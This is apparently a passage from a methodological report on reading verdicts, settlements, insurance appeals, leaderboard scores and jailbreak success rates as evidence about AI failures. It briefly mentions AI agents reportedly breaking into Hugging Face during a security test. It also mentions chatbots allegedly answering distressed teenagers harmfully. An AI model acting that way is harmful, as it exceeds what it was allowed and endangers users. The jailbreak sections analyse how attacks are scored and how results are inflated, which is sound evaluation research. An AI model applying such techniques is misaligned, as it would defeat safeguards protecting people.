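The recession study depends on the assumption that claims get weaker in a downturn. But employers who are laying people off might also discriminate more, which would make some claims stronger. The lower win rate cannot establish that claims were weaker, because the study was designed to test how win rates respond to weaker claims. Donohue and Siegelman later found that the relationship between win rates and the economy had changed, which they linked to legal changes that made compensation for lost wages less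 important.

Even a large change in win rates is hard to interpret when nobody knows what caused it. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *What's Happening in Federal Court?*, found that plaintiffs won almost 70% of the civil cases that American federal courts decided in the third quarter of 1985, but only about 30% ten years later. These figures cover every case in which a court declared a winner, including cases that ended without a trial.

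About 60% of the fall came from changes in the kinds of cases that courts decided. In 1985, more than a quarter of the decisions concerned veterans who had received too much in benefits. The government brought these cases and won almost all of them, and by 1994 they had practically disappeared. If plaintiffs won 70% of all cases, and a quarter were certain wins, they won 60% of the rest. Losing the certain wins could therefore lower the overall rate by ten percentage points without making any other plaintiff less likely to win.

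Lahav and Siegelman could not explain the remaining 40% of the fall in win rates, about 14 percentage points. Rates fell in areas as different as copyright, car accidents and medical malpractice, and only 3 of the 28 largest categories had a higher rate in 2016 than in 1985. Judges may have become less sympathetic to plaintiffs, but sensible plaintiffs would then have brought fewer weak cases or accepted smaller settlements, which should have limited the fall. A ten-year decline is hard to reconcile with such an adjustment.

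The recession study is more informative because there was a reason, before anyone looked at the verdicts, to expect weaker claims at particular times. Lahav and Siegelman started from the fall in win rates and had to look for a cause. They did learn how much of the fall came from changes in the mix of cases. The same check is worth making on any AI incident database before comparing one year with another.

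A similar test for AI would need a change in a system's failure rate that happened at a known date and did not affect people's willingness to report failures. A faulty update that the developer later withdrew might work, if reports recorded the system's version and the developer released usage figures.

### Explaining departures from 50%

Other researchers have asked why real win rates differ from the predicted 50%. Klerman and Lee describe a 1996 study in which Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller compared win rates across many types of case and used regression to separate the influence of several factors. Where defendants had more at stake, plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the evidence was borderline, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

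The effect is small compared with the fall from 50% to about 30% in the earlier example of unequal stakes. This may be partly because researchers rarely know the stakes in individual cases and have to guess them from the type of case. If many guesses are wrong, the measured effect will tend to be smaller than the real one.

Most of the other factors that Kessler and colleagues tested had more explanatory power. They included unequal information, disputes over the amount of damages, large sums of money, and lawyers whose interests differed from their clients'. These are sensible explanations, but a theory that allows so many reasons for win rates to differ from 50% is difficult to prove wrong. The study is more useful for identifying what influences win rates than for testing whether 50% is the natural starting point.

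Repeating it for AI lawsuits would require many verdicts, along with evidence from other sources of what each side knew and stood to lose.

### Why a win rate near 50% proves little

Many studies check whether plaintiffs win half of trials, and Klerman and Lee report that nearly all find they do not. This is weaker evidence against Priest and Klein than it seems, because they predicted 50% only when the stakes are equal and the parties' predictions are very accurate. Finding 50% would not prove them right either, because a court that tried a random sample of disputes would get the same result if half of all plaintiffs deserved to win.

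The medieval theft cases show that the check can mislead. Klerman expected a conviction rate below 50% at trial because defendants had more to lose, but juries convicted in 56% of the theft cases they tried. A researcher who saw only the trials would have concluded that the theory had failed. The conviction rate in settled theft cases was 75%, however, so selection had lowered the rate at trial, as predicted, from a high starting point. The number of theft cases was small, but a larger sample would present the same difficulty.

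The usual argument for expecting 50% in American courts is that nearly every case settles. Many lawyers put the figure at 95%, which Helland and colleagues trace to a possible misreading of a study of car insurance claims from 1962. In that study, 4% of claims went to trial and another 32% ended without a trial or payment, so 64% settled. They also discuss a more recent study by Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers, which found settlement rates of 57.7% and 71.6% in two federal courts. Even those figures are probably too high, because court records do not clearly separate settlements from cases that plaintiffs abandoned.

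A settlement rate of about two thirds is far from the conditions under which the model predicts 50%. With the 20-point threshold used earlier, even the closest disputes go to trial only 32% of the time, so the model cannot explain a third of all disputes going unsettled, however large the parties' errors. Some of these unsettled cases were dismissed by judges or dropped by plaintiffs, outcomes the basic model leaves out. But if even half of the unsettled cases reflected real disagreement, the parties' errors would still have to be large.

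New York's injury cases look much closer to those conditions. Of the cases that weren't abandoned, 98.5% settled, yet plaintiffs won only 29% of the cases that courts decided. Defendants may have had more to lose or known more about the facts, or trials may have been rare because they were expensive. Plaintiffs would also have won 29% of the time if there were no selection and 29% of them deserved to win.

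## Interpreting verdicts, settlements and appeals over AI systems

Too few AI lawsuits have reached a verdict for scholars to repeat the statistical tests they have run on other court cases. The disputes over Tesla's Autopilot are the closest substitute, because juries decided some and Tesla settled others. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road.

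### Tesla's trials and settlements

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in 2023. In Los Angeles, a jury rejected a woman's claim that the system had steered her Model S into the middle of a city street. The trial in Riverside, California, was the first over a death. Micah Lee died when his Model 3 left a freeway and hit a tree, and two surviving passengers sought $400 million. Their lawyer blamed a faulty steering command, while Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nothing showed Autopilot was on. *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (Nayak, 2023) listed five more lawsuits over deaths then pending.

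One of the five lawsuits came from the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose car hit a concrete barrier while he was apparently playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled it in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start (Fortune, *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer*, 2024). In July 2025 Tesla settled another, over the death of Jeremy Banner (Claims Journal, 2025).

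A third case went to trial in Miami that month. George McGee had dropped his phone and was looking for it when his Model S ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside a parked car. In May, the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla had refused. The offer became public only because the plaintiffs' lawyers later cited it when they asked Tesla to pay their fees (Insurance Journal, 2025).

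On 1 August 2025, the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, so Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Weeks later, Tesla settled two lawsuits over deaths in California, a month before their trials, according to Carrier Management. One was also on Nayak's list, so by then Tesla had settled at least three of the five cases and taken one to trial. In June 2026 it settled with the daughter of Johna Story, a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. By early September it had settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza, whose Model S hit a parked fire engine, with the trial less than two months away, according to Carscoops. The terms of all these settlements are secret.

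The Miami verdict isn't final. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, but Tesla appealed in March, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### What the verdicts show about Autopilot

Plaintiffs won one of these three trials. Even if the three were a random sample of disputes, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying win rate would run from about 1% to 91%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) overlooks both 2023 verdicts when it states that Tesla's other self-driving lawsuits had ended without a trial.

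The juries also answered different questions. The Riverside plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot had malfunctioned. The Miami plaintiffs mainly objected to its design, alleging that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't built for and did too little to keep them attentive. Both juries could be right, and a combined win rate would average their answers to different questions.

The result can also depend on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a commentary on the Miami case, notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing, so Tesla could win even if a jury took the same view of its conduct as the Miami jury did.

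The Miami verdict is more useful as evidence about a particular weakness. Federal investigators had already criticised Autopilot's driver monitoring after the Banner crash, in which the system gave no warning to put hands back on the wheel. They had subpoena powers and no damages to win, so their agreement with the Miami plaintiffs on this point counts for more than another verdict would. Together, the verdict and the investigators' criticism are good evidence that Autopilot in 2019 did too little to keep drivers attentive. They don't show how often that led to a crash, or whether later versions have the same weakness.

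A lawsuit that has not gone to trial is weaker evidence. In June 2026, a family sued Tesla after a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said Autopilot was on, as Stan reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026). Federal investigators found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

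That finding doesn't settle whether the crash belongs in a count of AI failures. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), but the Miami jury still held Tesla partly responsible. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether "failure" covers only malfunctions or also designs that encourage drivers to trust the system too much.

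The appeal may change the legal result without changing the evidence about the car. The Chamber, which filed its brief with other business and insurance groups, argues that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that Florida law does not require features that ordinary buyers wouldn't expect, and that some of the features the plaintiffs wanted create new dangers, such as braking for hazards that aren't there. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. If the court cancels the verdict, a database of verdicts will show one fewer loss for Tesla, even though the 2019 Model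 S monitored its drivers just as poorly as before.

### Why Tesla refused one settlement and accepted others

In the Priest–Klein model, a defendant refuses an offer that costs more than it expects to lose at trial. If Tesla thought that losing in Miami would cost $243 million, then by refusing to pay $60 million it implied that the plaintiffs' chances were below 25%, ignoring legal costs. If it also expected losing to cost it another $357 million in sales, it must have put their chances below 10%. But if it expected to pay only $43 million in compensation and no punitive damages, $60 million was too much even if it was certain to lose. The refusal is weak evidence of how strong Tesla thought its case was unless we know how much it thought losing would cost.

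One of several possible explanations for Tesla's later settlements is that the company learned from the verdict that juries would blame it even when a driver was obviously careless. Nine of the disputes described above ended in a verdict or settlement. Three of the five up to August 2025 went to trial, and none of the four since then did. If the three trials were distributed at random among the nine disputes, all three would fall in the first five about 12% of the time. The contrast is suggestive, but press reports may have missed quiet settlements from either period.

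Tesla settled the Huang and Banner cases before the verdict, so what it learned from the verdict can't explain those settlements. It settled with Huang's family less than six months after winning in Riverside, which should have made it more confident. Plaintiffs also learn from verdicts, and if they raise their demands as much as Tesla raises its offers, settlement becomes no easier.

Tesla's accounts also suggest that the company has not changed its mind much about the Miami case. In its first-quarter report, Tesla (2026) told investors that it had set aside only an "immaterial" amount for the verdict. The full $243 million would be about half of the $477 million profit it reported for that quarter. Evidently, Tesla either expects to pay much less or wants investors to believe that it will.

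Unequal stakes fit more of the history. As Carrier Management reported, much of Tesla's $1.4 trillion stock-market value depended on its plans for self-driving cars. A company in that position should settle cases it might lose and try the ones it expects to win. The Riverside trial looks like a case Tesla expected to win, because it could argue that Autopilot wasn't on. The Miami trial is harder to explain, because the stakes were already high when Tesla refused the $60 million. Perhaps Tesla thought McGee's behaviour made the case safe to try. If so, it was too optimistic, which fits the Priest–Klein model.

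Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* offers another explanation, which is that Tesla fears what a trial would make public. In May 2025, the judge in the Mendoza case found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and let the family rely on claims that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had made about it. Such evidence would embarrass Tesla whether it won or lost, so Tesla would have a reason to settle even cases it would probably win.

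This is plausible for Mendoza, but Tesla has also settled when no Autopilot secrets were at risk. In April 2026 it settled with the family of a passenger who died in a car going 116 miles per hour. The family blamed a Tesla technician for removing a speed limiter. In an earlier lawsuit by the driver's family over the same crash, a jury had found Tesla only 1% at fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles another wrongful death lawsuit, but not about Autopilot this time* (2026). Tesla may have thought a jury would be more sympathetic to a passenger than to the driver, or it may have become more cautious about juries in general.

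On the present evidence, unequal stakes are probably the main explanation, and the Miami verdict probably made Tesla more cautious. Settlement amounts would help to test this, since they should have risen after August 2025 if Tesla had become more pessimistic. Its future trials would also help, because Tesla should still try cases as favourable as Riverside if it fears only losing, but settle them if it fears the evidence.

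Tesla's settlements are not necessarily an admission, although Electrek calls them one. A company with a 5% chance of losing $243 million should be willing to pay about $12 million to avoid a trial, plus whatever it would save in legal costs. Without knowing the settlement amounts, an evaluator should not count the settled cases as proven failures or as false alarms.

Settlements can also create late entries in the OECD's incident monitor, like those described earlier. The OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026) is dated September 2026, but the Mendoza crash happened in February 2023.

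Some disputes leave the courts without a settlement or a verdict. Tesla's quarterly report describes a proposed class action over the company's claims about driver assistance. A judge sent four of the five plaintiffs to arbitration, a private process with no jury. The judge later allowed a smaller class of Californian customers who had not agreed to arbitration, but an appeals court has since undone that decision, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

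### Chatbot settlements and a public plaintiff

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from families in several American states who blamed the chatbots for teenagers' suicides and self-harm. No jury had heard any of the cases, so a count of verdicts would include none of them. The earlier example of unequal stakes also produced no verdicts, because a company that feared bad publicity paid every plaintiff.

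The families' complaints are still public after the settlements, and they quote from the conversations, so a reader can see how a chatbot responded to a distressed teenager. A trial would have added the companies' internal documents and their side of the story. Without one, an evaluator is left with untested allegations that lawyers chose to make the most persuasive case.

A grieving family that sues may want compensation and an end to the case, while a state may also want a court order, a precedent that binds other companies, and credit with voters. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*,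 2026).

Suppose that both sides think the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning 100 in damages, and that a trial would cost each side 10. If the plaintiff is a family, it would accept 40 and the company would pay up to 60, so they settle. If the plaintiff is a state that values a win at 200 because of the precedent, it will not accept less than 90, so the case goes to trial even though both sides agree on the odds. They might still settle if the company also agreed to change its safeguards, which could be worth a lot to the state and cost the company little.

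Government lawsuits should be less likely than private ones to end in a secret payment, though this is an inference. But they are no more representative. Attorneys general have limited staff and many harms to choose from, so they are likely to pick cases that are serious, winnable and already famous. An evaluator should keep government and private cases separate, since a few more government lawsuits could change the overall win rate without any change in how AI systems behave.

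### What reversed insurance denials show

Appeals against automated decisions far outnumber trials, but the people who appeal are also a selected group. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance for older people. The families allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on the reversal of about 90% of the denials that patients appealed. They also state that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

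An appeal rate of 0.2% and a reversal rate of 90% leave the error rate almost entirely unknown. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The error rate could be as low as 0.18%, if only those 180 denials were wrong, or as high as 99.98%, if only the 20 upheld on appeal were correct. Even this range assumes that every appeal was decided correctly.

The 0.2% also comes from a different market. The complaint's source, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (2023), by the health research organisation KFF, covers plans sold to individuals, mostly people under 65, on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers there reversed about 41% of appealed denials, less than half the reversal rate in the complaint.

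Appeals are much more common across Medicare Advantage. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. On these figures, between 9.6% and 97.9% of denials were wrong. The range is still very wide, but its lower end is more than fifty times as high as with the complaint's figures. However, KFF's figures cover all insurers and all kinds of care, while many of the disputes over nH Predict are about ending a nursing-home stay early, which has a separate appeals process.

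The reversal rate could be higher or lower than the true error rate, depending on who appeals. Patients are more likely to appeal when a denial is obviously wrong and a doctor is willing to help, which raises the rate. Doctors may also send records that the insurer hadn't seen, so some reversals correct missing paperwork rather than bad judgement. The rate falls if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal, if families facing a huge bill appeal with little chance of winning, or if insurers fix their most obvious mistakes after a phone call, before a formal appeal.

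The invented insurers below show how misleading the result can be.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 200 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
| Share of wrong denials appealed | 30% | 5% |
| Share of correct denials appealed | 2% | 15% |
| Appeals | 76 | 90 |
| Reversals | 60 (79%) | 30 (33%) |

Insurer B makes three times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is less than half as high.

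Checking a random sample of denials avoids this problem. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage, using 250 denied requests for advance approval from one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, although the reviewers did not consider the same evidence as an appeal would. The gap shows why denials that patients didn't appeal can't be assumed to be wrong as often as those they did, though the 13% figure is not an estimate for nH Predict.

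UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. If that is true, a wrong denial may not be the tool's mistake. Even if staff followed the tool every time, its error rate would have to include its predictions for patients whose care the insurer approved.

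In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore win without anyone finding out how accurate nH Predict is.

### Questions to ask of a verdict count or reversal rate

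- What did the court or reviewer decide? A jury may have found a malfunction, a bad design or a broken promise, and an appeals court may have ruled only on the size of the award.
- How many similar disputes ended in settlement, arbitration, dismissal or silence? If nobody knows, the win rate should not be used to estimate how often the system fails.
- Do the figures describe the same people, product and year? The complaint against UnitedHealth combined numbers from two insurance markets.
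- Did the person appealing bring new evidence? If so, the original decision may have been reasonable on the information available.
- Is the outcome final?
- What would the error rate be if all the unseen decisions were right, and what would it be if they were all wrong? If both answers are possible and far apart, the reversal rate alone can't show whether the system is safe.

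## Interpreting jailbreak rates and model scores chosen from many attempts

Unlike a plaintiff, who usually gets one verdict per lawsuit, a developer can score thirty versions of a model and publish only the best result. Similarly, a jailbreaker can post the one success after a week of failed attempts. The published result may be genuine, but how to interpret it depends on how many attempts were made, which readers seldom know.

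### What choosing the best score does

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model and tests each once. Each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. With 27 versions, it will be about 2.0 standard deviations above.

The table compares this developer with a rival that submits one model once.

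| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | Chance of beating an equally good rival | Chance of beating a rival that is better by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% | 45% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% | 68% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 96% | 81% |

The third column follows from counting: if eleven equally good entries compete and the developer owns ten of them, the developer has a ten in eleven chance of coming top. The last column is more worrying, because a rival with a clearly better model should beat a single submission about three times in four but beats the best of 27 less than one time in five.

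Most of the advantage of choosing the best score comes from the first few attempts, so a developer can gain a good deal from luck without running dozens of tests. An evaluator who knows the number of attempts can allow for this, as in the earlier drug example, but readers of a public leaderboard often don't know that number.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. Developers could test unreleased models there under invented names and see the results privately.

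For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tried to count these hidden entries. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 match-ups and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 27 versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. They also found 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they acknowledged that their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

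The team also simulated the gain from private testing. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but their detailed account reports about 50 points from 20. Neither figure comes from the scores of real private models. The team had to assume how much the versions differed in quality, and the result depends largely on that assumption. By the arithmetic above, gaining 50 points from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and gaining 100 from 10 requires about 65.

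LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the larger figure. The site operators' own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Their main objection, explained in an unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. According to the note, helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

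The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. A formula in the paper by Singh and colleagues implies that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical models should therefore gain about 14 points by chance. The paper gives 18 because it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain for such a small number of models.

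The disagreement is about the rest of the gain. Suppose the true scores of Meta's 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points (Singh and colleagues' illustrative value) and each version got 3,000 votes. The top-scoring version would then beat the mean score by 42 points on average. About 38 of those points would be a real advantage and 4 would be luck. The operators are right that new votes would remove the 4 points and leave the 38.

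But a real advantage on Arena means that a model is better at pleasing the people who vote there. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%.

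LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the size of the gain on the live site. That is fair, but the contrast with MMLU still shows that a model can improve at one kind of test without improving generally. Safety evaluators should be especially careful with scores based on votes, because voters may prefer the most flattering version, and their votes don't measure safety.

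### Identical models with different scores

Singh and colleagues also submitted real models to Arena. They entered the same small Cohere model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

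The operators replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer that enters both copies and publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise. Each margin was about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

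The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by luck, so at least part of it was probably real. Two pairs of models are too few to show how much developers usually gain.

### Arena's current rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of versions at once, such as three. By the table above, the average gain from luck would fall from 2.0 standard deviations with 27 versions to 0.85 with three.

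Arena has adopted neither proposal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, lets every developer test several versions of a model before release, as capacity allows. Developers see the results privately and may withdraw a model before testing ends. Arena lists only models that the public can use or will be able to use within two weeks.

Arena's main safeguard is to mark a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model privately before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. The operators originally planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers any model tested privately before release, but it doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

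New votes correct well for scores that were high by luck, but readers still can't learn from them how many versions the developer tried or how the others scored. The rules are stricter for models that are already public. Once Arena starts testing one, the test can't be stopped, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Outsiders can therefore trust those scores more than preliminary ones.

### Leaderboards where nobody hides anything

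Luck also inflates the top score when every developer submits one model openly, because a ranking puts the luckiest of several similar models first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of the test questions from 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again. They estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high.

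One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated excess. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 models.

The method was checked by ranking models on half of each benchmark's questions and scoring them again on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. These benchmarks measure ability, but a safety leaderboard would have the same problem if it ranked many similar models on a few hundred questions.

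Hidden versions make the problem worse, though usually by less than simple arithmetic suggests. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores are not fully independent. If two copies always gave the same answers, they would get the same score on a fixed set of questions, and testing the second could not raise the highest score.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions can be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders can't measure that similarity because they never see the private versions, and it is easy to get wrong even with the data. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the questions but 0.46 for the score the leaderboard used, because a small maths test caused most of the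 variation in that score.

Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its model's lead stopped being statistically significant. A model that its developer chose in advance needs a lead of about 1.64 standard errors to pass a standard one-sided test. If the developer chose the best of 27 versions, a lead of 2.90 standard errors is enough, however the versions are related. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and 391 of the leads fell short of even the 1.64 threshold. For most neighbouring ranks, the published scores could not show which model was better, even if the developers had tested no hidden versions.

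### What counts as a successful jailbreak

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that a judge scores as successful under stated conditions. Researchers often count by request instead of by attempt, so an attack succeeds on a harmful request if any of several attempts gets an answer. The rate then depends on the number of attempts as well as on the attack, the model and the judge.

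Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) raised an early concern about judges in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They suspected that many published jailbreak rates included useless answers that judges had counted as successes. Yong and colleagues, for example, had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when Souly's team tried to reproduce that result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

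"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared several automatic judges with five paid human raters, who scored 1,361 answers for how far the model had given in to a harmful request. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only searched for phrases of refusal scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Most of the other older judges also scored answers too high. The paper's own judge, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, was only 0.01 too high.

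Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models and usually got much lower scores than the original papers had reported. Part of the reason was that the jailbreaks made the models less capable, and those that were best at preventing refusals also tended to make the answers worse. A researcher who scores jailbreaks by how often the model doesn't refuse will therefore tend to overrate those jailbreaks.

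These tests used models that are now old, but researchers still disagree about how to score an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the results with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and an AI judge that followed Souly's instructions. The table shows three of the attacks.

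| | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | AI judge of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Attack B | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Attack C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Attack A was the best of the eight by the first two methods and the worst by the third. The team read 50 of the final answers that attack A produced from one model, and 31 only restated the request. That supports the third method's low figure for attack A. But Nguyen and colleagues did not have people rate the answers independently, so for attack B nobody knows whether the classifier missed real successes or the AI judge counted failures as successes.

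### More tries, higher rates

If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K. That is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90. The same attack on the same model can therefore have a reported success rate about 60 times as high in a paper that allows 90 tries as in a paper that allows one.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of tries allowed can reverse how attacks rank. On one model, one attack beat another by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the other got only one. When each could collect up to five, the first attack lost by 50 points. The team also changed how the first attack searched for answers, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

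They then sent the same 50 requests, without the attacks, to Llama 2, a model from 2023, a hundred times each. In the main experiment, none of these plain requests had succeeded under any of the three scoring methods. After a hundred tries, the search for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, and the AI judge counted half. A test that asks each question once can therefore miss failures that a user who keeps asking would find.

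Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one answer in 200. If a single flagged answer counts as success, the measured success rate with 100 tries per request will be about 39%. Someone who checks the judge on individual answers and finds it 99.5% accurate could easily miss this.

### Rerunning published attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked the published success rates of 30 attacks by rebuilding them with AI coding agents and running them again. The new rates were 0.26 percentage points higher on average. Fourteen attacks had higher rates than their papers reported, fourteen had lower rates and two had the same rate.

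Individual attacks differed more from their published rates than this seemingly encouraging average suggests. The typical gap was 5.7 points in either direction, and individual gaps ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. The procedure also favoured high results, because the agents got a second chance to repair a rebuilt attack that fell more than ten points short, but not to investigate one that did too well. On the published figures, the repairs raised the overall average by about two points. Without them, the reruns would have averaged one or two points below the original rates, which is still close.

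The result doesn't contradict Souly's. Fang and colleagues used each paper's own definition of success, its main reported setting and, where they could, its own judge. A rerun like this can show that a number is reproducible, but not that the judge was right or the setting typical, because it reuses both.

Small implementation details also greatly affect an attack's success rate. When the agents rebuilt five of the attacks from the papers alone, the average success rate was 66.5%. With the original code as well, it was 86.3%. The papers had reported 77.0%. If an evaluator rebuilds an attack from its description and it mostly fails, the failure may reflect gaps in the description more than the model's resistance to the attack.

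Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge. Against GPT-5.1, the success rates averaged 29.5% but ranged from 0% to 94%. Against GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never worked, and one worked 82% of the time. By choosing which attack to report, a developer could truthfully publish a 0% success rate for either model, while a critic could publish 94% for GPT-5.1 or 82% for GPT-OSS-120B.

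### When the best setting understates the danger

Most attacks have settings, and researchers tend to report results from the settings that work best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two attacks under many settings against small open models, using 100 harmful requests. It reported the success rate of the best setting, the average success rate over all settings, and the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded.

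| Attack and model | Settings | Average | Best setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, Mistral-7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| First attack, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Second attack, Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Second attack, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Second attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The best setting's success rate overstates some risks and understates others. In the third row, that rate is 81%, five times the average, so someone who picked a setting at random would usually do much worse. But other settings broke every request in the remaining 19%, so a developer who protected the model only against the requests in the 81% would leave the rest open. In the last row, the model looks fairly safe at 17%, but it complied with 43% of the requests across all settings.

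Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings break different requests. This may be true, but extra tries could explain much of the difference. In the first row, three variants of the attack succeeded 53%, 55% and 69% of the time at their strongest. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on 93% of requests, slightly more than the 88% the team found. The study ran each setting once, so it can't show how many requests the best setting would have broken in three runs. The distinction may not matter much to a defender, since an attacker can either try several settings or repeat the best one.

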